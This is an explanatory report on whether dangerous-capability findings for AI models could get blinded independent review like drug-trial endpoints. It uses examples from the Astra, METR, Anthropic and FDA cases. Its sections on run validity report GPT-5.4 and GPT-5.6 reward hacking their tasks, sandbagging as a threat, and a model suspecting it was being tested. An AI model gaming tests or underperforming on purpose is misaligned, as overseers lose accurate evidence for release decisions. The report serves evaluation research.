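# Independent blinded review of dangerous capability evaluation results

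## What is a dangerous capability finding, and what is blinded independent review?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, mostly before release, and usually judge the results themselves. Drug trials have a similar problem, because the company paying for a trial has a large stake in how doctors read the patients' scans. Cancer researchers often address this with blinded independent central review, in which one outside group judges every patient's outcome without knowing which treatment the patient received.

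A dangerous capability finding is a conclusion, drawn from test scores, that a model has a particular dangerous ability, that it lacks it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The finding can be wrong even when the scores are accurate, for instance because the questions had little to do with the harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, therefore asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

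### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions that the model answers and a person or program marks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to current practice from an association of AI developers, lists several. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that an attacker might want. Another is a set of virology troubleshooting questions, on which developers compare models with medical professionals. A developer can complete a round of automated question sets within days. But knowing the answers is not the same as being able to do harm with them, since somebody who picks the right growth medium from four options may still fail at the laboratory work.

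An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It may run hundreds of commands, and the transcript is the full record of what it wrote and did. In harder versions, the model has to find unknown software flaws and chain them into a working attack without human guidance.

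An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not, on the same tasks. The second group still has a search engine and other ordinary tools, so the trial measures what the model adds to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring this instead of whether a model ever produces dangerous text. A model could recite a lot of dangerous published chemistry and add nothing to what a library offers, or it could help a novice past the step where novices usually fail without ever printing a forbidden recipe. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the real concern, but they cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

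A poor score in any of these tests may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Developers often test a version of the model with its safety refusals reduced, because they expect a determined attacker to get around the refusals anyway. They also have to consider that a model might underperform on purpose.

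### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or a rule, that requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

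Developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, links such frameworks to laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has since loosened its commitment. Its February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company declined to promise that it would carry out those recommendations alone.

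OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the whole sequence. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

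Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In expert-led sessions, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later with extra monitoring of the model's actions, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

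OpenAI set the threshold, organised the tests, interpreted the results and decided how to respond. It still reached the less convenient conclusion about capability, so a company that judges its own model does not always favour a finding of "safe". Outsiders have more difficulty checking the judgement when a developer places a model just below the threshold, because the developer then has less reason to publish the evidence.

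Thresholds leave plenty of room for that kind of judgment. One developer's threshold for weapons depends on whether a model gives "material uplift" to a non-expert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the developer never defined how much uplift is material. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out one of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research.

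Under the February version of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the assessment, separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers likewise separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it. Nobody outside the developer has a settled role in this review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that companies and governments base important release decisions partly on these evaluations, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

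### Endpoints and the hazard ratio

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the new treatment or a comparison, usually the standard treatment or a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups end up similar in age, severity of illness and other factors, including ones nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the treatment or from luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference that large.

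A trial's endpoint is the outcome it is designed to measure. The simplest endpoint in cancer research is overall survival, the time until a patient dies. Measuring this can take years, so many trials instead use progression-free survival, the time from entering the trial until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

Trialists usually sum up the result as a hazard ratio: the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. Take an invented trial with 100 patients in each group. The treated patients contribute 800 months of observation between them, and 40 of them have an event, meaning that the tumour grows or the patient dies. That is 40 ÷ 800, or 0.05 events per patient-month. The comparison patients contribute 600 months and have 60 events, or 0.10 per patient-month. The hazard ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, so a treated patient who has had no event so far runs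 half the risk of having one in the next month. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 favours the treatment. (Real trials estimate the ratio with a statistical model that lets the rates change over time, but the number means much the same.)

How much to trust that 0.5 depends on who counted the events. Two doctors with opposite hopes for the drug will record the same date of death, but they may disagree about whether a tumour has grown enough to count as progression. Under RECIST, the usual rules for solid tumours, the reader of a scan chooses which tumours to follow, adds up their diameters, and reports progression once the total has risen by at least 20%, and at least 5 millimetres, from its lowest point. New tumours also count as progression. If the lowest total was 50 millimetres, the threshold is 60, so a reader who measures 58 reports that the patient is stable,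 while a reader who measures 61 on the same scan reports progression. The two readers might also have chosen different tumours to follow, or disagreed about whether a faint new spot was cancer.

Suppose that in the invented trial, the treating doctors honestly judged ten treated patients to be stable, but an outside reviewer would have judged that their disease had progressed. Counting those ten as progressed raises the treated group's events to 50 and the hazard ratio to about 0.63. The drug still looks useful, but much less effective than before.

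Local assessment, by the doctors or staff who ran the trial, is open to this kind of drift in open-label trials, where doctors and patients know who receives which treatment. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), all employees of Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, explain in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)* that a doctor may unintentionally delay calling progression in a patient on the new drug. The error can also run the other way, when a doctor takes a patient off the new drug early to spare them side effects. They add that central review was less common before 2006, when most trials had overall survival as their main endpoint. Demand for outside review grew with the use of progression as an endpoint, because progression, unlike survival, has to be judged by a reader.

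### Blinded, independent, central, external

The term "blinded independent central review" combines three properties, and discussions of AI testing often add a fourth, "external", as if it implied the other three. A reviewer can have any one of the four without the others.

A blinded reviewer does not know which group a case belongs to. Blinding guards against detection bias, which occurs when knowing or guessing the group distorts a reviewer's judgment, but it does not remove a reviewer's loyalty to the developer. Suppose an employee of an AI developer owns shares in the company and grades a tenth of the plans from its uplift trial with the group labels removed. That employee is blinded but not independent, and has reviewed only part of the results. Some company-run studies do use blinding. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta,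 Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon staff, experts graded attack plans without knowing whether the planner had used a model.

Blinding the reviewers is also separate from blinding the trial. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who receives which treatment. In an open-label trial they do know, but researchers can still send the scans to readers who don't. Either kind of blinding can fail. Lian and colleagues point out that a drug's distinctive side effects may reveal to the doctor who is taking it.

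Independence means having no financial, career or reputational stake in the answer. A reviewer can be independent without being blinded, central or external. For example, a radiologist on a fixed salary at a hospital taking part in a drug trial may have no tie to the drug's maker and gain nothing from either result. The radiologist is not blinded if the file shows which drug each patient takes, not central if they read only that hospital's scans, and not external because they work for the institution treating the patients. By contrast, the separate assessment teams inside AI companies have some distance from the people who built the model, but a delayed launch still costs their employer money.

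Review is central when one group judges every case. A few readers with the same training will apply a rule more consistently than doctors at a hundred hospitals, but if the group misreads the rule, the error affects every case. An AI developer's in-house team that grades every transcript, knows which model produced each one and hopes for a quick release is central but has none of the other properties.

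An external reviewer works outside the organisation that ran the test. A consultant who knows which model is being tested, reads a sample of the transcripts and depends on contracts from the developer for income is external and well informed, but neither blinded nor independent. Anthropic recognised in its February 2026 policy that external reviewers may not be independent. It committed to choosing outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and ruled out teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. A reviewer who met those conditions would be external and independent, but still not blinded, because they would read Anthropic's full risk report on its own models and comment on it publicly.

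Blinded independent central review in a drug trial aims for all four properties together. It is an open question whether the same combination would make dangerous capability findings more trustworthy, and experience with trials points to three problems. Qualified reviewers often disagree about the same case, which trialists call reader discordance. Cases can also drop out of an analysis for reasons related to the outcome they would have had. This is called informative censoring, and central review is susceptible to it. Finally, whoever pays for a study may tilt its design, judgement or reporting towards their own interests, and this sponsor bias can enter long before any reviewer sees a case.

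## Where does judgement decide the result of a capability test?

People have to make six decisions before a developer can tell the public that a model is above or below a threshold. They decide how hard to try to elicit the model's best performance, whether each run is valid, whether it succeeded, and what score a free-text answer earns. Then they decide whether the total crosses the threshold and what the developer should do about the result.

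Endpoint review, in which outside reviewers judge the outcomes of individual cases, would cover only some of these decisions. In a drug trial, the people who read the scans don't choose the dose or decide whether the drug goes on sale. This division of roles applies fairly well to AI tests.

| Decision | Nearest counterpart in a drug trial | Who usually makes it in an AI test | Would endpoint review cover it? |
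|---|---|---|---|
| How hard to elicit | Choosing the dose | The team running the test | No |
| Is the run valid? | Is the scan readable? | The testing team | Yes |
| Did the run succeed? | Has the tumour grown? | A scoring program, sometimes with human checks | Yes |
| What does a free-text answer score? | How large is the tumour? | Expert graders or another AI model | Yes |
| Does the total cross the threshold? | Is the benefit large enough? | The developer's safety staff and executives | No |
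| What follows? | Approve, restrict or refuse the drug | The developer's executives | No |

### How human review halved one result

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR times paid professionals on most of them. The model attempts each task six times, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs, and a program checks whether each attempt met the task's success criteria. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

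When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Once METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI describes the case in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), its guide to testing by outside organisations.

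Overturning a fairly small share of runs can produce a fall of that size. In an invented example, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. With a horizon of 13 hours, the model completes 13 ÷ 21, or 62%, of eight-hour tasks. With a horizon of 6 hours, it completes 6 ÷ 14, or 43%. Reviewers would therefore cut the horizon from 13 hours to 6 by overturning about one in five of all eight-hour runs, along with similar or smaller shares at other lengths.

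The change affects how GPT-5.4 compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 11 hours. GPT-5.4 would have looked slightly ahead at 13 hours, but it looks well behind at 6. METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the 13-hour figure was already near the limit of what the test can measure.

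METR's usual procedure resembles endpoint review in several ways. Staff flag suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models, then several people check the flagged runs and decide any changes to the scores. They work outside the company that built the model, but METR's description doesn't mention hiding the model's identity from them. Some of the decisions also require judgement. A model that copies a hidden answer file clearly hasn't done the task, but a model that uses a permitted tool in a way nobody foresaw is harder to classify. METR (2026) could not give a robust figure for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended so much on how it counted the cheating runs.

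### How hard did the testers try?

METR's reviewers could correct only the runs they had. METR's staff had already chosen the harness, which is OpenAI's term for the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They try out different setups on a small set of practice tasks before running the full test. OpenAI points out that a harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish a task that it never completes with a simpler harness.

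The computing budget also affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the limit for models working on simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a particular budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

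Developers have sometimes got this badly wrong. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a set of hacking tests on which Meta reported a score of 5% and other researchers reached 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman still thinks the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's score could no longer be used to rule the danger out. Google DeepMind once recalculated its score on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of research tasks where METR had already got 0.51 with the previous version, although Anthropic cautioned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because outsiders can't see enough of the testing to make a systematic comparison, so they show how large the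 errors can be but not how common they are.

A reviewer reading transcripts might notice that a model gave up early or ran out of budget, and could mark the run as inconclusive. But the reviewer can't tell from transcripts what the model would have done in runs that never took place. If the testers allowed one attempt when a real attacker would make fifty, the finding would be too low even if every transcript were marked correctly.

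Developers also have some influence over elicitation when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This should make underestimates less likely, but it also means the evaluators depend partly on the developer to tell them what good elicitation looks like.

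### Is the run valid, and what is it worth?

OpenAI's playbook lists five things that can make a score misleading. Reward hacking and contamination, where the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up, usually push the score up. Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) push it down. Broken tasks can do either, because a missing file may make a task impossible and an answer left in the wrong folder makes it trivial.

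Discarding a success because the model cheated makes the model look less capable, which suits a developer that hopes to release it, while discarding a failure because the task was broken makes it look more capable. Reviewers who see only the apparent successes can therefore only lower the estimate, however honest they are. METR partly addresses this by repairing broken tasks and checking whether the model had enough budget. An outside panel would also need to see a sample of the failures.

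Reviewers can spot some invalid runs only if they can read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when it understood that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. The model answered almost every question correctly, so the scores gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found none in the comparison runs. OpenAI treats the scores as reassuring and the reasoning as grounds for caution. Qualified reviewers could easily disagree about whether such runs are valid evidence.

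Free-text answers need a different kind of judgement, because a program can mark a multiple-choice question but a grader has to decide whether a two-page plan for fixing a failed virus culture would work. STREAM, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, therefore asks developers to say who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, the developer should say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human graders or other automated graders. Agreement rates would help to show how much an outside panel could add. Where trained graders nearly always agree, a second reading will change few scores, unless the graders share a bias.

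Even when a test is marked correctly, the choice of which version to use can make the result misleading. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model had improved. A blinded panel that re-marked OpenAI's original answers would only have confirmed that both models scored 59%.

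### Do automatically scored tests need reviewers?

It is reasonable to object to using human reviewers for tests that a program can score, because they would bring back the inconsistency that automatic scoring removes. The program applies the same rule to every run, and neither a financial stake in the developer nor the model's name can affect its output, so the scoring is in effect already blinded.

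The objection is right about bias during scoring. But a program scored METR's tasks for GPT-5.4, and it counted the reward hacks as successes. It could check whether the final state of the files met the criteria, but not whether the model had reached that state by doing the task.

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that, on a small set of real software tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. This result only partly applies to dangerous capabilities. Maintainers may reject working code because it's hard to read or poorly documented, but a hacker wouldn't care about either and may only need code that works.

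Even when a scoring program confirms that the model retrieved the hidden text, it may not show how. The model may have broken into the system, as intended, or found the text in a file that somebody forgot to delete. It may also have recognised the flaw from its training data, which was OpenAI's worry about Astra. Somebody has to read the transcript or build a new test to find out.

So automatically scored tests do need reviewers, but they could read all the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest instead of scoring everything again. Suppose that 5% of the unflagged successes are reward hacks. A random sample of 60 unflagged successes would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of containing at least one. If reviewers found one, the testers would know that their flags were missing hacks and that they should look further. The sample would be too small to show exactly how many hacks remained,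 and it would help only if the reviewers could recognise a hack.

### Why does a strong score count as safe?

Testers next decide whether the scores show that the model has reached the threshold. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, argues that developers seldom explain how they decide this. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to its High threshold for biology but had not reached it. The model was approaching the maximum score on one of the four tests OpenAI reported, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never said why those results put the model below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

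The same complaint applies to the other large developers. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with human experts. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published a pass mark for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what the marks meant or which tests had determined its decision. In computer security, OpenAI reported that Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, but didn't say what score it would have considered concerning.

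Stein-Perlman argues that a reader who sees a model beat the experts, and then reads that it's safe, needs a reason. This holds even if none of the models was dangerous. One reader of the post suggested that the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be little use to somebody building a weapon. That would make very demanding pass marks sensible. The same reader admitted that this reasoning made it hard to see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. The defence may well be correct about the tests, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that reasons this way can say so in its report, along with the evidence that would change its mind.

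Another reader asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is. STREAM answers part of that question. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and it deals with the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Besides the details of grading, it asks for:

- the capability and the threat that each test is meant to bear on, with an example question;
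- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores;
- the performance of human experts or some other point of comparison;
- the results that would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer wrote them down beforehand;
- the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they meant.

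If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and print that party's statement instead.

Reed and colleagues checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against this list. All three reports came from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of the time. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately. All three researchers then met to resolve differences, by majority vote when they couldn't agree, and invited the companies to object.

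At least one report fully met each of eight criteria out of 23, and at least one report at least partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 tests ranged from 8 of 22 to 11 of 20.

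Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would have overturned a conclusion. Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about the last of these. Reed and colleagues also added expert scores to Gemini's six results and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison is uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind might have had a good reason for still judging the model safe, but readers couldn't tell from the published scores that this judgement needed explaining.

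The comparison covers only question-based tests in chemistry and biology, and it acknowledges that other observers might score some items differently. It also expresses some sympathy for developers who prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of fixing a pass mark. It suggests that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and remain free to revise it.

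By late 2026 the same difficulty had reached higher thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Under Anthropic's current policy, that threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist at every stage from design to deployment, which no set of graded answers can settle directly. Anthropic also writes the threshold it judges itself against, and revised this one in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely.

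The threshold for automated AI research depends even less on individual test runs. One way to meet it is for AI to progress twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and better algorithms together multiply a model's effective scale by 9. At double the rate, the year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. To apply the rule, somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI.

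*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, which gave the view that this particular model had not met the threshold.

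Blinded grading of transcripts would have done little to settle the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR contributed by reading the company's private reasoning and redoing the calculation, which required knowing whose figures they were.

### Who decides what happens next?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the designated officer report their final decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are already creating.

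Outside reviewers see the full assessment within a week of the board seeing it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. It requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the trust asks for one.

OpenAI gives the corresponding role to its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI cited expert assessments alongside its test results.

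The executives have a good deal of freedom at this point. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it improved its safeguards and rewrote its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic had clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if its policy doesn't require it. Endpoint reviewers could have corrected the scores that either company's executives saw, but they would have had no say in whether to pause.

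## How does central review work in drug trials?

Central reviewers in a drug trial have no say in the final decision either. They judge the evidence on each patient under rules that the trial's sponsor, usually the drug's maker, wrote beforehand, and hand over their readings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018) describes the process for scans in detail. It is guidance, not law, so a sponsor can work differently if it still meets the underlying regulations.

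### Writing the rules before the scans arrive

The sponsor sets out the rules in a document called an imaging charter. It covers how hospitals should take the scans, who will read them and in what order, how readers should measure a tumour, and what happens when they disagree. For tumour endpoints, the FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) recommends having a charter for the independent review in place before the study starts.

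If a sponsor set the rules for the review after seeing the readings, it could choose the ones that made its drug look best. For example, some scans will be too blurred to use, and the choice of which to exclude could change the result. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor to state in advance what makes a scan unreadable, who decides, and how the analysis will handle the missing data.

Small technical choices in the charter can also change the endpoint itself. A change to how readers measure tumours may alter what "progression" means, even if the definition in the trial's main protocol stays the same. The FDA suggests a final check of the charter against the protocol and the statistical plan. Sponsors can also test the reading process in a pilot study, using images that won't appear in the trial. If they have to change the charter later, they should record the change and its possible effect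 on the results.

The charter also covers the readers. They should have no other role in the trial that might bias them, such as treating its patients. The sponsor may limit how many scans they read in one session, because tired readers do worse.

Reed and colleagues found little of this kind of commitment in AI developers' reports.

### One patient's scans

Ana, an invented patient with lung cancer, joins an open-label trial and receives the new drug. She has a scan at the start and another every six weeks. Her doctor judges her stable at weeks 6 and 12, sees progression at week 18, and takes her off the drug.

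The hospital sends each scan to a central reading facility, where staff log it, check its quality and ask for a repeat if it is unusable. They remove Ana's name, other identifying details and any marks on the image that might sway a reader. The readers don't learn which drug she takes or what her doctor concluded. Cytel's *Blinded Independent Central Review in Oncology Trials* (2025), a guide from a company that sells statistical services to drug makers, advises against sharing the central readings with the treating doctor, so Ana's doctor doesn't see them.

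A scan can still contain clues about the patient after its labels are removed. The FDA gives the example of a brain scan that shows the shrinkage typical of old age. A reader who notices the shrinkage may expect other features common in older patients, and so find them more quickly.

Two radiologists then read Ana's scans separately. They see the scans in the order the hospital took them, but they don't know at the start how many there are. If they could see that the series ended at week 18, they might guess that her doctor had seen progression then. After reading each scan, the radiologist locks the measurements and the verdict, and so can't revise the week 6 results after seeing week 12.

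| | Start | Week 6 | Week 12 | Week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's doctor | First scan | Stable | Stable | Progression |
| Reader 1's total diameter | 52 mm | 40 mm, stable | 49 mm, progression | Not needed |
| Reader 2's total diameter | 70 mm | 60 mm, stable | 66 mm, stable | 75 mm, progression |

Reader 1's total rose by 22.5% between weeks 6 and 12, passing RECIST's 20% threshold for progression. Reader 2 had chosen different tumours to follow, and their total had risen by only 10% at week 12 and by 25% at week 18.

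Under this trial's charter, a disagreement about the date of progression goes to a third reader, the adjudicator. In "forced" adjudication, the adjudicator must choose one of the two existing readings, and here chooses Reader 1's. In "open" adjudication, which Cytel describes as less common, the adjudicator could have given a new date.

Sponsors also choose what counts as a disagreement. They may compare the readers visit by visit and call in the adjudicator whenever the totals differ by more than a set number of millimetres. Ana's case could then have gone to adjudication at the first scan, when the totals were 18 millimetres apart. The charter also needs a rule for whose measurements go into the analysis when the readers agree, such as using Reader 1's by default.

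The trial therefore records Ana's progression-free survival as 12 weeks, whereas her doctor's reading would have made it 18. This makes the new drug look slightly worse, but it isn't evidence that her doctor was biased, since the adjudicator could easily have agreed with Reader 2. The FDA accepts that readers of the same image "may justifiably disagree", and notes that the share of cases needing adjudication can indicate how subjective the endpoint is.

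The central facility keeps an audit trail for every reading, with date and time stamps in the archive, and preserves the original readings even if somebody later rereads the scans. The sponsor has to keep its records for at least two years after the drug's approval and must let the FDA see the images on request. During the trial, managers can mix test scans in with the real ones to check whether a reader's judgments are still consistent. A reader who has become inconsistent may need retraining or replacement.

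The facility then sends the readings to the sponsor, the drug's maker. The FDA expects the sponsor or its chosen analysts to do most of the analysis. The sponsor writes the charter, pays for the readings and calculates the hazard ratio, but it doesn't decide when Ana's cancer progressed.

### Committees that classify heart attacks and strokes

Trials of heart drugs often count events such as heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure. A doctor usually can't confirm these from one image, so a committee of doctors works from case files. *Methods for safety and endpoint ascertainment*, by Fanaroff, Haque and colleagues, describes the process. When a hospital reports a possible event, it sends supporting documents to the trial's coordinating centre. The committee's doctors, who don't know which trial treatment the patient received, then check the file against a written definition,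 which usually combines symptoms, examination findings, test results and the care given for the event.

Suppose a hospital reports a heart attack, but the patient's blood markers of heart damage rose and fell too little to meet the definition. The committee rejects the report and may conclude that the patient had unstable angina, a related condition. It would also reject the report if the chest pain came from pneumonia, or if a heart attack probably happened but the hospital's documents lacked the evidence to establish it.

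Committees usually reject about a quarter of the events that hospitals report, according to Fanaroff and colleagues. In two trials with a combined 24,215 patients, the committees rejected 26% and 44%. Some of the rejected reports were probably correct but lacked paperwork, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often hospitals get the diagnosis wrong.

This model resembles AI transcript review more than scan reading does, because the reviewer has to work out from a long written record what happened and whether it meets a definition. However, a classification committee sees only the events that somebody sends it. Scan reading mostly avoids this weakness, since every patient in Ana's trial has regular scans. Many coordinating centres search their safety reports for missed heart attacks and strokes, much as METR searches transcripts for suspicious runs.

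Specialists disagree about whether these committees are worth having. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which runs large trials, recorded a debate on this in *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), its summary of a workshop with American and European regulators. Scott Solomon, a cardiologist, argued that hospitals in many countries apply definitions inconsistently, and that the resulting noise can hide a drug's effect. A committee avoids this inconsistency by applying one definition throughout.

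Chris O'Connor, also a cardiologist, replied that committees can hide an effect too. CHARM-Preserved tested the drug candesartan in one form of heart failure and narrowly missed its main goal on the committee's count. O'Connor thought the hospitals' count would probably have led to approval. In PARAGON-HF, a trial of another heart failure drug, the result became statistically significant when researchers included events that hospitals had reported but the committee hadn't confirmed. O'Connor also pointed out that a doctor at the bedside knows things that aren't in the file.

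These examples don't establish which count was right. The committees may have thrown out real events and left too few to show a benefit, or they may have prevented two false positives. Both trials were double-blind, so favouritism by hospital doctors probably doesn't explain the difference, but luck might. Other participants at the workshop said that committees aren't always stricter than hospitals, and that the need for a committee depends on the trial.

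At the same workshop, Bram Zuckerman of the FDA gave a working definition of independence. He said that committee members should be qualified experts with no conflicts of interest, and that neither the sponsor nor the trial's doctors should have inappropriate influence over them.

### Who can stop a trial?

A classification committee decides whether an individual patient had a heart attack. A separate safety monitoring board, made up of outside doctors and statisticians, decides whether the drug is causing too many heart attacks by comparing the treatment groups while the trial is still running. The board can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial, and sponsors normally follow such advice.

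Committee members have to be blinded, but the board would be useless if it couldn't tell the treated group from the control group, because 20 severe reactions split evenly between them mean something quite different from 20 in the treated group alone.

This kind of imbalance ended REGULATE-PCI, a trial of the experimental blood thinner REG1. Fanaroff and colleagues report that unexpectedly many patients on REG1 had allergic reactions, one of them fatal, and that the trial stopped after enrolling 3,232 of a planned 13,200 patients. A blinded reviewer could have classified every reaction correctly without noticing the imbalance.

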